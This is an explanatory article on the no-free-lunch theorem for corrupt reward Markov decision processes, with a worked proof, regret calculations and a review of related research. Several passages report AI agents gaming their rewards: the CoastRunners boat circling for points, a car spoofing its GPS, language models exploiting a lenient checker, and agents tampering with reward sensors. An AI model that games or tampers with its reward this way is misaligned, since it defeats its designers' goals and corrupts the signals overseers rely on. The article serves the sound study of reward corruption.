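# The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt reward Markov decision processes

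## Describing a learning problem in which the reward signal may be wrong

The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt reward Markov decision processes is a result in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical scores, called rewards. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent receives the rewards its designers want it to collect. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption and proves that if the received rewards may differ from the intended ones in any way at all, every agent does badly in some environment. The theorem's scope depends on how "environment" and "badly" are defined and on what the agent can see.

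### A robot, a kitchen and a shower

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. In a simplified version, the house has two rooms, the kitchen and the shower, which are the *states*. At every step the robot takes one of two *actions*, "go to the kitchen" or "go to the shower", and stays put if it chooses the room it is already in. A *transition function* T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. This robot always reaches the room it chooses, so all its probabilities are 0 or 1. Each state has a *reward* between 0 and 1. In this example, a step of kitchen work is worth 0.5 to the household and a step of standing in the shower is worth 0.

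These components make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy in this house is to stay in the kitchen.

The short circuit adds a second set of numbers. The **true reward**, written Ṙ(s), is what the designers want maximised: 0.5 in the kitchen, 0 in the shower. The **observed reward**, R̂(s), is the number the robot receives: 0.5 in the kitchen, 1 in the shower. A **corruption function** C turns one into the other:

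R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The subscript in C_s indicates that the distortion can vary from state to state. In the kitchen, C_s is the identity, r ↦ r, so a true reward of 0.5 is observed as 0.5. In the shower, it is the constant function r ↦ 1, so the sensor shows 1 whatever the true reward is. A **corrupt state** is one whose observed reward differs from its true reward, and the shower is the only one in this house.

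A **corrupt reward MDP**, or CRMDP, is the whole package:

μ = ⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩

Here S, A and R are finite sets of states, actions and possible rewards between 0 and 1, T is the transition function, Ṙ assigns a true reward to each state, and C is the corruption function. Without C this is an ordinary MDP. One could list the observed reward function R̂ instead of C, since the only reward the agent observes in state s is C_s(Ṙ(s)), but C also specifies what the sensor would have shown if the true reward had been different.

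An ordinary learning algorithm, given R̂ as its reward, moves into the shower and stays there. The wrong reward need not be large to cause this. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a cycle of three states: a waiting state with a true reward of 0, a stepping stone with −1, and a goal with M. The observed reward is correct everywhere except on the stepping stone, where it is M/20. If M is large and the wait is long enough, the policy that maximises observed reward stays on the stepping stone forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

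### What the agent knows

Everitt and colleagues model the agent's uncertainty about its environment μ with a **class of CRMDPs**, a set M of environments that share the same states, actions and possible rewards. The agent knows M but not which member of it is μ. To build a class, one picks a set of transition functions, a set of true reward functions and a set of corruption functions, and includes every combination. Any assumption about how the reward might go wrong is therefore made by choosing these sets.

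A class for the robot might have two members. In both, the kitchen has a true reward of 0.5 and the shower sensor is stuck at 1. In the first, the shower's true reward is 0, as before. In the second, the household badly wants its shower scrubbed and the robot scrubs whenever it is in there, so the shower's true reward is 1. The stuck sensor is therefore correct in the second member, and that house has no corrupt state.

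In either case, the robot sees a reward of 0.5 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Two environments are **observationally equivalent** if they give the agent the same observations whatever it does.

A policy in this setting takes the observed history, s₀ r̂₀ a₁ s₁ r̂₁ … aₙ sₙ r̂ₙ, and returns the next action, or probabilities for the next action. The history does not include the true reward Ṙ, which represents what the designers want, because the only reward the agent observes is R̂. If the policy could read Ṙ directly, it would not need the sensor and the problem would not arise.

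The definition places no other restrictions on a policy, such as limits on memory or computing power. A policy may explore, keep statistics, assign probabilities to the members of the class, or treat suspiciously high observed rewards as evidence of a fault. Any existing or future learning algorithm that gets its information through states and observed rewards is a policy in this sense. However, no policy can act differently, except by chance, in two observationally equivalent environments.

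### Measuring the loss

**Regret** is the true reward an agent loses compared with a policy that knows the environment. Write Ġ_t(μ, π, s₀) for the total true reward that policy π can expect over t steps in environment μ, starting from state s₀. Then

Reg(μ, π, s₀, t) = max_π′ Ġ_t(μ, π′, s₀) − Ġ_t(μ, π, s₀)

and the **worst-case regret** over a class is the largest regret the policy suffers in any member:

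Reg(M, π, s₀, t) = max_{μ∈M} Reg(μ, π, s₀, t)

(Everitt and colleagues also count the reward of the starting state in their definition. Every policy collects that reward, so it cancels out of the regret.)

This definition of regret is standard except that it uses the true reward. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which deals with uncorrupted problems, also compares the reward that an optimal policy and the learner collect in the same time. In such problems the learner sees the rewards being summed, but in a CRMDP it does not, so a robot in the shower could record a perfect score even if its true reward was low.

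Now let the robot start in the kitchen and run for ten steps. If the shower is worth 0, the best policy stays in the kitchen and earns 10 × 0.5 = 5. If the shower is worth 1, the best policy goes there at once and earns 10. Subtracting what three simple policies earn gives their regrets:

| Policy | Regret if the shower is worth 0 | Regret if the shower is worth 1 | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
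| Always in the shower | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Always in the kitchen | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Five steps in each | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

No policy improves on the last row. Suppose a policy spends n of the ten steps in the kitchen on average. Its regret is (10 − n)/2 in the member where the shower is worthless and n/2 in the other. The two members are observationally equivalent, so n is the same in both. The two regrets therefore add up to 5, and the larger is at least 2.5.

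Running the robot for longer does not help either. Over t steps, the best achievable worst-case regret is t/4, or a quarter of a point per step. A class is **learnable** if some policy's worst-case regret per step goes to zero as the number of steps grows. This class is not learnable, even though it has only two members and the robot knows exactly what they are.

### Why corruption is harder than noise

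Reinforcement learning handles rewards well when they are only noisy. Suppose the kitchen reading scatters around its true value of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of n readings has a standard error of 0.3/√n, or 0.03 after a hundred visits. If the shower reading is 1 on each of a hundred visits, the shower's reward would seem the most precisely measured in the house, judging by scatter alone.

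Noise does not even have to be unbiased to be tolerable. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in the automatic checkers that score language models during training, work through the case where an answer is truly right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0). If the checker accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects right ones with probability ρ⁻, then

expected observed reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × true reward

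With both error rates at 0.2, wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.2 and right answers 0.8. The gap is smaller than it would be without errors, but right answers still average higher, as they do whenever the two rates add up to less than 1. The formula assumes that the error rates depend only on the true reward. A corruption function can violate this assumption, because C_s can be the identity in one state with true reward 0 and the constant 1 in another.

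Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared two kinds of checker error by training two small language models on decimal sums. Randomly flipping a moderate share of the checker's verdicts delayed learning but left the final result roughly unchanged. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models began writing Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with an intact checker.

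The direction of the error also mattered. When the checker rejected correct answers written in one format, training only slowed down, because the model could switch to another format and receive accurate rewards. A corrupt state whose observed reward is too low seems to do little harm as long as the agent can reach an equally good state whose observed reward is correct.

Gupta and Joshi find much the same pattern across 58 studies, except that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

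"Corruption" has another meaning in the literature. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), an adversary alters a limited fraction of the reward samples. After enough visits, most samples for each state and action are unaltered, so if rewards are otherwise free of noise, the median of all the samples is the true value. In a corrupt state, every sample is wrong in the same way, so the median is wrong too, as with the robot's shower readings, whose median is 1. A guarantee against corrupted samples therefore does not protect against a corrupt state.

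### Where the model came from

The worry that an agent might pursue its reward signal at the expense of its task predates the CRMDP. In the extreme case, called wireheading, the agent takes over the reward channel. Ring and Orseau formalised this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with the "delusion box", an agent-controlled program that converts each observation from the environment into another before the agent receives it. They argued that an idealised reinforcement learner will set the box to output a reward of 1 forever. If r̄ is the reward the agent expects without the box, it will do this at the latest once the probability it assigns to such a box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds when r̄ = 0.5.

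In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) made the distortion a property of the state. In their model, a judge looks at state s and issues an inner reward, which a "self-delusion function" d_s turns into the reward the agent receives. This function is the same as C_s, except that the agent acts only once. They also assumed that delusion arises only when the agent deliberately causes it. The 2017 model extends the setting to many steps and drops that assumption, so it also covers accidents and badly chosen scores.

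The standard example of a badly chosen score comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. No sensor had failed, and the agent had not tampered with anything. Modelled as a CRMDP, the race has a true reward that depends on finishing place or time, and a corruption function that raises the observed reward while the agent circles the lagoon. Some researchers distinguish tampering with the reward process from exploiting a reward that works as built. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022)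 calls this distinction somewhat imprecise and treats the CRMDP as general enough to cover both.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of a small boat-race grid and recorded both the observed reward and a hidden reward that stands in for the true one. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. GPT-5-mini also collected less observed reward (9.43 against 24.07), so looping was a poor strategy by either measure, which weakens the case that the model was exploiting the observed reward. In their tomato-watering task, which is closer to a CRMDP, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward and 3.41 in hidden reward.

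### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's restrictions are only for convenience. In the shorter conference version, Everitt and colleagues note that limiting rewards to the range from 0 to 1 keeps the exposition simple and that the results hold more generally. The model can also represent rewards that depend on actions as well as states, but this requires a larger state space.

Three other simplifications are more substantial, and Everitt and colleagues list all three among their open questions. The number of states is finite, so an agent that can get everywhere can in principle visit every state and never has to generalise from one to another. The corruption function C is fixed, so a given state distorts its reward the same way on every visit, and nothing the agent does changes C. The agent also always knows which state it is in. All three make the agent's job easier, so we have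 no reason to expect an agent that fails under them to do better without them.

A fixed corruption function C can still represent wireheading if the state includes the condition of the sensor. "In the kitchen with a working sensor" and "in the kitchen with a rewired sensor" are then two states with different distortions, and an agent that rewires its sensor moves from one to the other without changing C. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) models tampering explicitly, with agents that can alter the reward function or the information fed into it. In one example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

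The third simplification may also fail for that car, because a receiver that misreports position can mislead the agent about its state as well as its reward. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) models both faults by replacing the observed reward and the observed next state with arbitrary values, each with a small probability. However, these faults occur at random, so the model does not cover a sensor that fails every time the robot enters the shower.

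## Proving that no agent can succeed when any corruption is possible

Even with only two possible houses, the robot could not tell a worthless shower from a valuable one and lost a quarter of a point per step. The same problem arises in any class of environments that allows every reward function and every corruption function. Everitt and colleagues prove that each environment in such a class has a counterpart that looks identical to the agent but reverses which policies are good and which are bad.

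### The theorem

The result is Theorem 11 in their paper, and it has two conditions:

- The possible rewards R = {r₁, …, r_n} are evenly spaced from r₁ = 0 to r_n = 1, including both ends.
- The class M contains every true reward function, meaning every way of assigning a reward in R to each state, and every corruption function, meaning every way of assigning an observed reward in R to each pair of a state and a true reward.

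Then for every policy π, starting state s₀ and number of steps t,

Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ max_π̌ Reg(M, π̌, s₀, t)

The policy π̌ on the right-hand side is the one with the largest worst-case regret. Even the best possible policy therefore has at least half as much worst-case regret as π̌.

The theorem puts no condition on the transition functions. The bound holds even if the class contains only one, so that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the state. It also holds for every t, not only in the long run. A policy may be optimal in many members of the class, but there is always at least one, depending on the policy, in which it loses at least this much.

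The even spacing ensures that 1 − r is a possible reward whenever r is. The set {0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1} has this property. The condition is stronger than necessary, since {0, 0.1, 0.9, 1} also has the property but is not evenly spaced. The set {0, 0.5, 0.6, 1} lacks it because 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 is missing. In the conference version, Everitt and colleagues require evenly spaced rewards without stating that 0 and 1 are among them. This makes little difference, because if the rewards ran evenly from 0.2 to 0.6, one could replace r by 0.8 − r and use the same proof.

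### The proof, step by step

1. Take any environment μ in the class, with true reward Ṙ and corruption function C. Its **reversed environment** μ⁻ has the same states, actions and transitions, but

   Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

   The class contains all reward functions and all corruption functions, so it contains μ⁻.

2. Work out the observed reward in μ⁻:

   C⁻_s(Ṙ⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C_s(Ṙ(s)) = R̂(s)

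   The new corruption function undoes the reversal and then applies the old distortion. Every state therefore shows the same number in both environments.

3. Follow the policy π through both environments. It starts in the same state and observes the same reward, so it chooses its first action with the same probabilities. The transitions are the same too, so the next state and the next observed reward also have the same probabilities, and so on for every later step. The two environments are observationally equivalent, and π has the same **occupancy** in both, meaning the same expected share of time in each state.

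4. Add up the true rewards. A visit to state s earns Ṙ(s) in μ and 1 − Ṙ(s) in μ⁻, which makes 1 in total. Over t steps,

   Ġ_t(μ, π, s₀) + Ġ_t(μ⁻, π, s₀) = t

5. Let B be the highest and W the lowest total true reward that any policy can expect in μ. By step 4, a policy that earns W in μ earns t − W in μ⁻, and no policy can earn more there. The worst policy in μ is the best one in μ⁻.

6. Add up the regrets of π in the two environments:

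   [B − Ġ_t(μ, π, s₀)] + [(t − W) − Ġ_t(μ⁻, π, s₀)] = B + t − W − t = B − W

7. The larger of two numbers is at least their average. In μ or in μ⁻, π therefore has a regret of at least (B − W)/2.

8. B − W is also the largest regret that any policy can suffer in μ. Choose μ to be the member of the class where B − W is largest. Then (B − W)/2 is half of the most that any policy can lose anywhere in the class, which is what the theorem states.

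The original has two small inconsistencies, but neither affects the result. The paper defines total true reward as a sum over steps 0 to t, which makes t + 1 rewards, while the proof sums over steps 1 to t. Under the paper's definition, the constant in step 4 would be t + 1, which would still cancel in step 6. Everitt and colleagues also write that μ and μ⁻ give the same probabilities over histories, but the histories in their formula include the true rewards, which differ. Only the observed part of the history has the same probabilities, which is enough for step 3.

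### Standing in the shower or baking cakes

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the house robot, which can stand in the shower or do something else, such as baking cakes. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and that the sensor shows 0.75 while the robot bakes and 1 while it showers. The following two environments fit these readings:

| State | Observed reward | True reward in μ | True reward in μ⁻ |
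|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In μ, the shower has short-circuited the sensor and the baking reading is correct. In μ⁻, the shower reading is correct and the baking reading is too high. The corruption function for baking is the identity in μ and x ↦ 1 − x in μ⁻, which turns 0.25 into 0.75. The corruption function for the shower is the constant x ↦ 1 in both.

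Over ten steps, four policies do as follows:

| Policy | True reward in μ | True reward in μ⁻ | Regret in μ | Regret in μ⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bake | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Always shower | 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Bake once, then shower | 0.75 | 9.25 | 6.75 | 0.75 |
| Five steps of each | 3.75 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

In every row the true rewards add up to 10, as in step 4, and the regrets add up to 7.5, as in step 6. An ordinary learning algorithm that tried both rooms and stayed in the one with the higher reading would follow the third policy. A robot that takes a perfect score as a sign of a fault would follow the first. Each of these policies does well in one environment and badly in the other.

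This pair guarantees a loss of 3.75, but the class in the theorem contains a worse pair. In one of its environments baking is truly worth 1 and the shower 0, in the other these values are swapped, and the readings are still 0.75 and 1 in both. Then B − W is 10, so no policy can keep its worst-case regret below 5.

The true rewards in the two houses of the earlier example are also the reverse of each other, since reversal turns 0 into 1 and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

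### Two corruption functions are enough

With two rooms and five possible rewards, there are 5¹⁰ corruption functions, or nearly ten million. The proof needs very few of them. Step 1 is the only place where it uses the richness of the class, and all it asks is that the class contain the reversed partner of μ. Consider a class with just two corruption functions:

- honest everywhere: C_s(r) = r in every state
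- reversed everywhere: C_s(r) = 1 − r in every state

Replacing r with 1 − x turns each of these into the other. If the set of reward functions is closed under reversal, meaning that it contains 1 − Ṙ whenever it contains Ṙ, the class contains every environment's partner and the rest of the proof is unchanged. For the robot, readings of 0.75 for baking and 1 for the shower then have exactly two explanations. Either the sensor is accurate and the shower is better by 0.25 per step, or the sensor is reversed, the true rewards are 0.25 for baking and 0 for the shower, and baking is better by the same amount.

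This version shows that the theorem holds even when observed and true reward are closely connected. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising because allowing all corruption functions leaves effectively no connection between the two, which is a fair description of the full class. In the two-function class, however, knowing whether the sensor is honest would let the agent work out the true reward of every state. The agent still fails because it cannot learn this from its observations. What matters is whether the missing information determines which policy is best, however much else the signal reveals. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that, without further assumptions, even an agent that can also observe the rewards of states it is not in cannot distinguish a world with no corrupt state from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way.

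The result can hold even when the class contains only one corruption function. Suppose the sensor is dead and shows 0.5 in every state. Reversal leaves this function unchanged, so the function is its own partner and the class doesn't have to include any others. Knowing that the sensor is dead therefore does not help the agent.

The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats essentially this case, in which an agent must choose a policy without any information about which reward function applies. It uses "proportional regret", which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. If R and −mR + b are both possible reward functions, for some m > 0 and any b, then every policy has a proportional regret of at least ½ for at least one of them, provided that some policies do better than others. The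 result covers discounted rewards, where later steps count for less.

A partner's rewards may therefore be stretched or shifted as well as reversed. For ordinary regret, stretching changes the unavoidable loss. If the partner's rewards are reversed and only half as far apart (m = ½), that loss is a third of B − W instead of a half.

### Reversed rewards in practice

A single sign error in a program can reverse the reward everywhere. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a case in which researchers were training a language model to write text with positive sentiment, and a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that keeps the model close to natural language. The result was fluent text with negative sentiment, which the paper calls "maximally bad output".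 A person who reads such text can see that something is wrong, but the learning algorithm receives only the reward, and measured by that reward the training went well.

Faults of this kind can also arise through training. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took an existing reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which they had labelled the harmful answer as the better one. Before this further training, the reward model did not score the harmful answer higher in any of their 799 test pairs. Afterwards, it did so in 99 per cent of the medical pairs and 86 per cent of pairs from seven other fields, such as law and home repairs.

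For comparison, they trained another copy to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. Across all the test pairs, this control model scored the sound answer higher by 2.98 points on average, while the harmful model scored the harmful answer higher by 2.63. The standard deviation was 2.26 for both. An agent could therefore hardly tell from the size of the gaps which model was scoring it.

The reversal was incomplete. On pairs built around open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, the medically trained model preferred the harmful answer only 17 per cent of the time. But a reversed partner only has to reverse the reward in states the agent can reach, so for an agent that only gives advice, a fault like this comes fairly close to a reversed partner.

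### How to look for a reversed partner

Few real problems meet the conditions of Theorem 11 to the letter, since designers nearly always know something about their sensors. It is therefore more useful to run the proof on the problem at hand:

1. List everything that is certain about the true reward and about the corruption. The class consists of all environments that agree with this list.
2. Write down the environment that seems most likely, with the true and the observed reward of every state the agent can reach.
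3. Replace each true reward r by 1 − r and leave the observed rewards alone. (If the rewards run from a to b, use a + b − r.)
4. Check whether anything on the list rules out these reversed true rewards.
5. For each state, check whether anything on the list rules out a sensor that shows R̂(s) when the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s). Only this one value of the corruption function matters, because the agent never sees what the sensor would have shown for other true rewards.

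If nothing on the list rules out the partner as a whole, every agent loses at least (B − W)/2 in the likely environment or its partner. When B − W also grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it does if the agent can stay in a good state or a bad one, the class is not learnable.

If something does rule the partner out, it helps to write down exactly what, because any claim to have escaped the theorem rests on that fact. The fact may concern either the corruption or the true reward. For example, a designer may know that the sensor cannot be reversed in the kitchen, or that most states have a true reward of 0. The second fact rules out any reward function that gives most states the value 1, whatever the sensor does.

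Ruling out the exact partner does not prove that an agent can learn. Suppose the household is certain that baking is worth 0.75 and that the sensor reads it correctly. The reversed environment is then ruled out, because it would need baking to be worth 0.25. But the shower, which the sensor reads as 1, may still be worth 0 or 1. Over ten steps, a robot that bakes for a share x of the time loses 7.5 × (1 − x) if the shower is worthless and 2.5 × x if it is valuable. The robot minimizes its worst-case loss by baking three quarters of the time, but it still loses 1.875 in either case.

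The same averaging argument covers any two observationally equivalent environments μ₁ and μ₂. If B₁ and B₂ are the best total rewards in each, every policy has a regret in one of them of at least

½ (B₁ + B₂ − max_π [Ġ_t(μ₁, π, s₀) + Ġ_t(μ₂, π, s₀)])

This is positive unless a single policy is best in both environments. For a reversed pair, the term in square brackets is t for every policy, and the formula reduces to (B − W)/2. So if step 4 or 5 eliminates the exact partner, one can look for another environment with the same observed rewards and a different best policy.

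### Why a better agent does not help

Step 3 of the proof applies to every policy, and the definition of a policy sets no limit on computing power.

More data usually helps a learner because it lets the learner tell possible environments apart. Lower bounds for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, also use pairs of environments. The standard recipe, given in the lecture slides for the course *DDA4230* (2025), is to pick two problems that are hard to tell apart, where what is good in one is bad in the other. If their average rewards differ by Δ, it takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials to distinguish them. The learner loses some reward during those trials, but its regret per step still goes to zero. The observed rewards in μ and μ⁻ are identical, so no number of trials can distinguish them.

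Exploration fails for the same reason. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives a contrasting example, in which a learner watches a demonstrator who always takes action 0 and gets a reward of ½. Action 1 would give a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. No learner can keep its worst-case regret below ¼ by watching alone, the same figure as for the robot in the two houses. But a learner that tries action 1 once finds out which environment it is in and can avoid any regret after that. The robot can't find out which house it is in by trying the shower, because it observes a reward of 1 in both houses every time.

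Richer observations alone do not change this. Suppose the robot has a camera and can see sparks from its sensor whenever it showers. The sparks are then part of the state, but they are evidence of a fault only if the class excludes environments in which the sensor sparks and is still right. The class in Theorem 11 does not exclude any environments.

In the table above, splitting the time equally (or tossing a coin at every step) lowers the worst-case regret from 7.5 to 3.75. Randomness cannot lower it further, because the proof uses expected rewards throughout, and the expected rewards of a randomised policy add up to t like those of any other policy.

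### Treating the reward as evidence

A more promising idea is for the agent to use the observed reward only as evidence of what the designers want, instead of trying to maximize it. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent the CR agent. It starts with a probability for each environment in the class and updates these probabilities as it observes states and rewards. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward, so it has no incentive to stand in the shower just to get a high reading.

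The CR agent is still a policy, so the theorem applies to it. One can also see directly where it gets stuck. After any observed history h, Bayes' rule gives

P(μ | h) / P(μ⁻ | h) = [P(μ) / P(μ⁻)] × [P(h | μ) / P(h | μ⁻)]

The last factor compares how probable the history is in the two environments. By step 3 it always equals 1, so the agent's relative confidence in μ and μ⁻ stays where it was at the start. If the agent initially considers μ nine times as likely as μ⁻ and these are the only two candidates, it bakes forever. Its expected regret over ten steps is then a modest 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.75, but its regret if μ⁻ is the true environment is 7.5. (Everitt and colleagues also prove that the CR agent can fail badly when only a few states are corrupt.)

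It is reasonable to judge an agent by its expected regret when a sensor reversed in every state is very unlikely, and people treat most measuring instruments this way. If the chance of a reversed sensor is 1 per cent, an agent that trusts the sensor loses on average only 1 per cent of B − W. The theorem does not contradict this, since it concerns the worst case. But the figure of 1 per cent has to come from knowledge of how the sensor was built or how it has behaved in known conditions, because the agent cannot get it from the readings.

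*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether a general preference for simple explanations could take the place of such knowledge. It covers a closely related problem, in which an agent tries to infer what a person wants from what the person does. The person is described by a reward function R and a "planner" p, a rule that turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The behaviour is a distorted version of what would be best for R, much as the observed reward is a distorted version of the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply Theorem 11 to an agent that has to act on the person's behalf, and conclude that it risks at least half of the maximum regret.

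Here too, each pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward has a reversed partner (−p, −R), where −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R). The two pairs produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a chess player who wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and is very bad at losing. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Converting one pair into the other takes only two minus signs, so in any reasonable programming language their shortest programs are about equally long, and a preference for short programs does not distinguish them.

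For a reward sensor, the honest explanation is probably a little shorter, since the reversed one needs two extra subtractions. This gives the honest explanation an initial advantage, but its size depends on the programming language and experience cannot increase it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs what they call normative assumptions, which it cannot derive from observation alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational.

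## How large the unavoidable loss is, and when it disappears

By Theorem 11, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. In the same paper's conclusion, Everitt and colleagues make a claim that sounds stronger, that without some assumption about the corruption "no agent can outperform a random agent". The two statements do not obviously agree. A robot that picks one of ten rooms at random may lose far more than half of the maximum, and the theorem leaves open whether a cleverer policy could lose only half. Everitt and colleagues give only the lower bound, but a few more steps give the exact loss, which shows when each statement holds.

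### Regret as a distance between occupancies

Fix the transition function, the starting state and the number of steps t. A policy with occupancy d, where d(s) is the expected share of the t steps it spends in state s, earns t × Σ_s d(s) Ṙ(s) in true reward. Compare it with a policy that knows the environment and has occupancy d′. Per step, the first policy falls short by

Σ_s [d′(s) − d(s)] Ṙ(s)

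This shortfall is largest when Ṙ is 1 in every state where d′ exceeds d and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the sum of the positive differences d′(s) − d(s), which is the *total variation distance* between the two occupancies. This distance is the share of time one would have to reassign to turn one occupancy into the other. If one robot spends 60 per cent of its time baking, 30 per cent cleaning and 10 per cent in the shower, and another spends 20, 30 and 50 per cent, the distance between them is 0.4.

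When all corruption is allowed, the class contains this most damaging reward function whatever the sensor shows, because some corruption function turns any true reward into any reading. So, for any policy π that ignores its readings,

worst-case regret of π per step = max_{d′ ∈ D} TV(d_π, d′)

where TV is the total variation distance and D is the set of occupancies that the agent can achieve under the given transitions. A policy that reacts to its readings has one occupancy for each pattern of readings, and its worst-case regret is the largest of the resulting distances. Reacting to the readings therefore cannot lower the worst-case regret below what the best fixed occupancy achieves.

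The best policy has the occupancy whose distance to the farthest point of D is smallest, and that distance is the *radius* of D. The worst policy has an occupancy at one end of the longest line segment across D, with endpoints a and b, and its regret per step is the length of that segment, the *diameter*. By the triangle inequality, the distances from any occupancy c to a and to b add up to at least the diameter, so at least one of them is at least half the diameter. This gives Theorem 11 again for a single transition function. If the class contains several, applying the same argument to the one with the largest diameter gives the general bound.

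Only the reward values 0 and 1 matter in the formula, so a finer scale of possible rewards does not change the unavoidable loss. The loss also does not depend on the corruption functions. A robot whose sensor might be distorted in any way has the same unavoidable loss as one whose sensor is known to be dead, provided that every true reward function is possible in both cases. If the agent's actions have no effect on where it spends its time, D is a single point and the unavoidable loss is zero.

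### Two rooms, ten rooms

Suppose the agent can move from any of n states to any other in one step, or stay where it is. If we leave the starting state out of the count, the agent can divide its time among the n states in any way.

Let d(s) be the fraction of time the agent spends in state s. The occupancy farthest from d puts all its weight on the agent's least-visited state, and its distance from d is 1 − min_s d(s). This distance is smallest when the agent visits all n states equally, so the unavoidable loss per step is 1 − 1/n. A policy that stays in one state forever has the largest possible loss, 1 per step.

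| Number of states | Lower bound from Theorem 11 | Exact unavoidable loss per step | Loss of the worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |

In this setting, the claim that "no agent can outperform a random agent" holds exactly. A robot that picks a room uniformly at random has a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step, and no other policy has less. The regret is the same whether the robot picks a new room at every step or picks once and stays there, because its expected time in each room is the same.

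The random choice has to be over states, because choosing *actions* at random may not spread the agent evenly over states. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states in which one action leads to the first state and all the others lead to the second. With ten actions, an agent that chooses among them at random spends 90 per cent of its time in the second state. If the reward can be corrupted in any way, this agent's worst-case regret is 0.9 per step, while the worst-case regret of an agent that divides its time equally between the two states is only 0.5.

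The factor of one half is exact with two freely accessible states, and it can also be exact with more. For example, suppose ten rooms are arranged in five pairs along a fixed loop, and at every step the robot must move to the next pair and choose one of its two rooms. If it tosses a coin each time, it loses at most 0.5 per step, while the worst policy loses 1. The loss would be larger with ten freely accessible rooms, because a random choice would find the single good room one time in ten instead of half the time. In general, the factor is exact if D has a centre of symmetry, because no point of D is then farther from the centre than half the diameter.

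Knowledge about the corruption can also reduce the loss to 0.5 per step. In the example with the ten freely accessible rooms, suppose the sensor is either accurate everywhere or reversed everywhere. Once the robot has seen all the readings, only two true reward functions remain possible. It can then split its time evenly between the rooms with the highest and lowest readings, and in the long run it loses at most 0.5 per step instead of 0.9. The class is still not learnable.

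### When every policy earns the same on average

The statement about random agents holds much more widely if one looks at averages instead of worst cases. Take any prior, meaning any assignment of probabilities to the members of the class before the agent has observed anything, that gives each environment μ the same weight as its reversed environment μ⁻. The true rewards of a policy in μ and μ⁻ add up to t. Averaging over all such pairs gives

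Σ_μ P(μ) Ġ_t(μ, π, s₀) = t/2 for every policy π

This holds for any transitions and every kind of random agent, and it also means that no agent does worse than a random one. Observation does not help an agent tell μ from μ⁻, since no history changes the odds between them. In the earlier example with baking and the shower, always baking and always showering have the same average of 5 over ten steps under equal weights.

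The average loss can be much smaller than the worst-case loss. Suppose each of ten freely accessible rooms has a true reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and all corruption functions are equally likely. An informed robot nearly always finds a room worth 1, while every uninformed policy averages 0.5. The expected regret is therefore about 0.5 per step, whereas the worst-case regret is at least 0.9.

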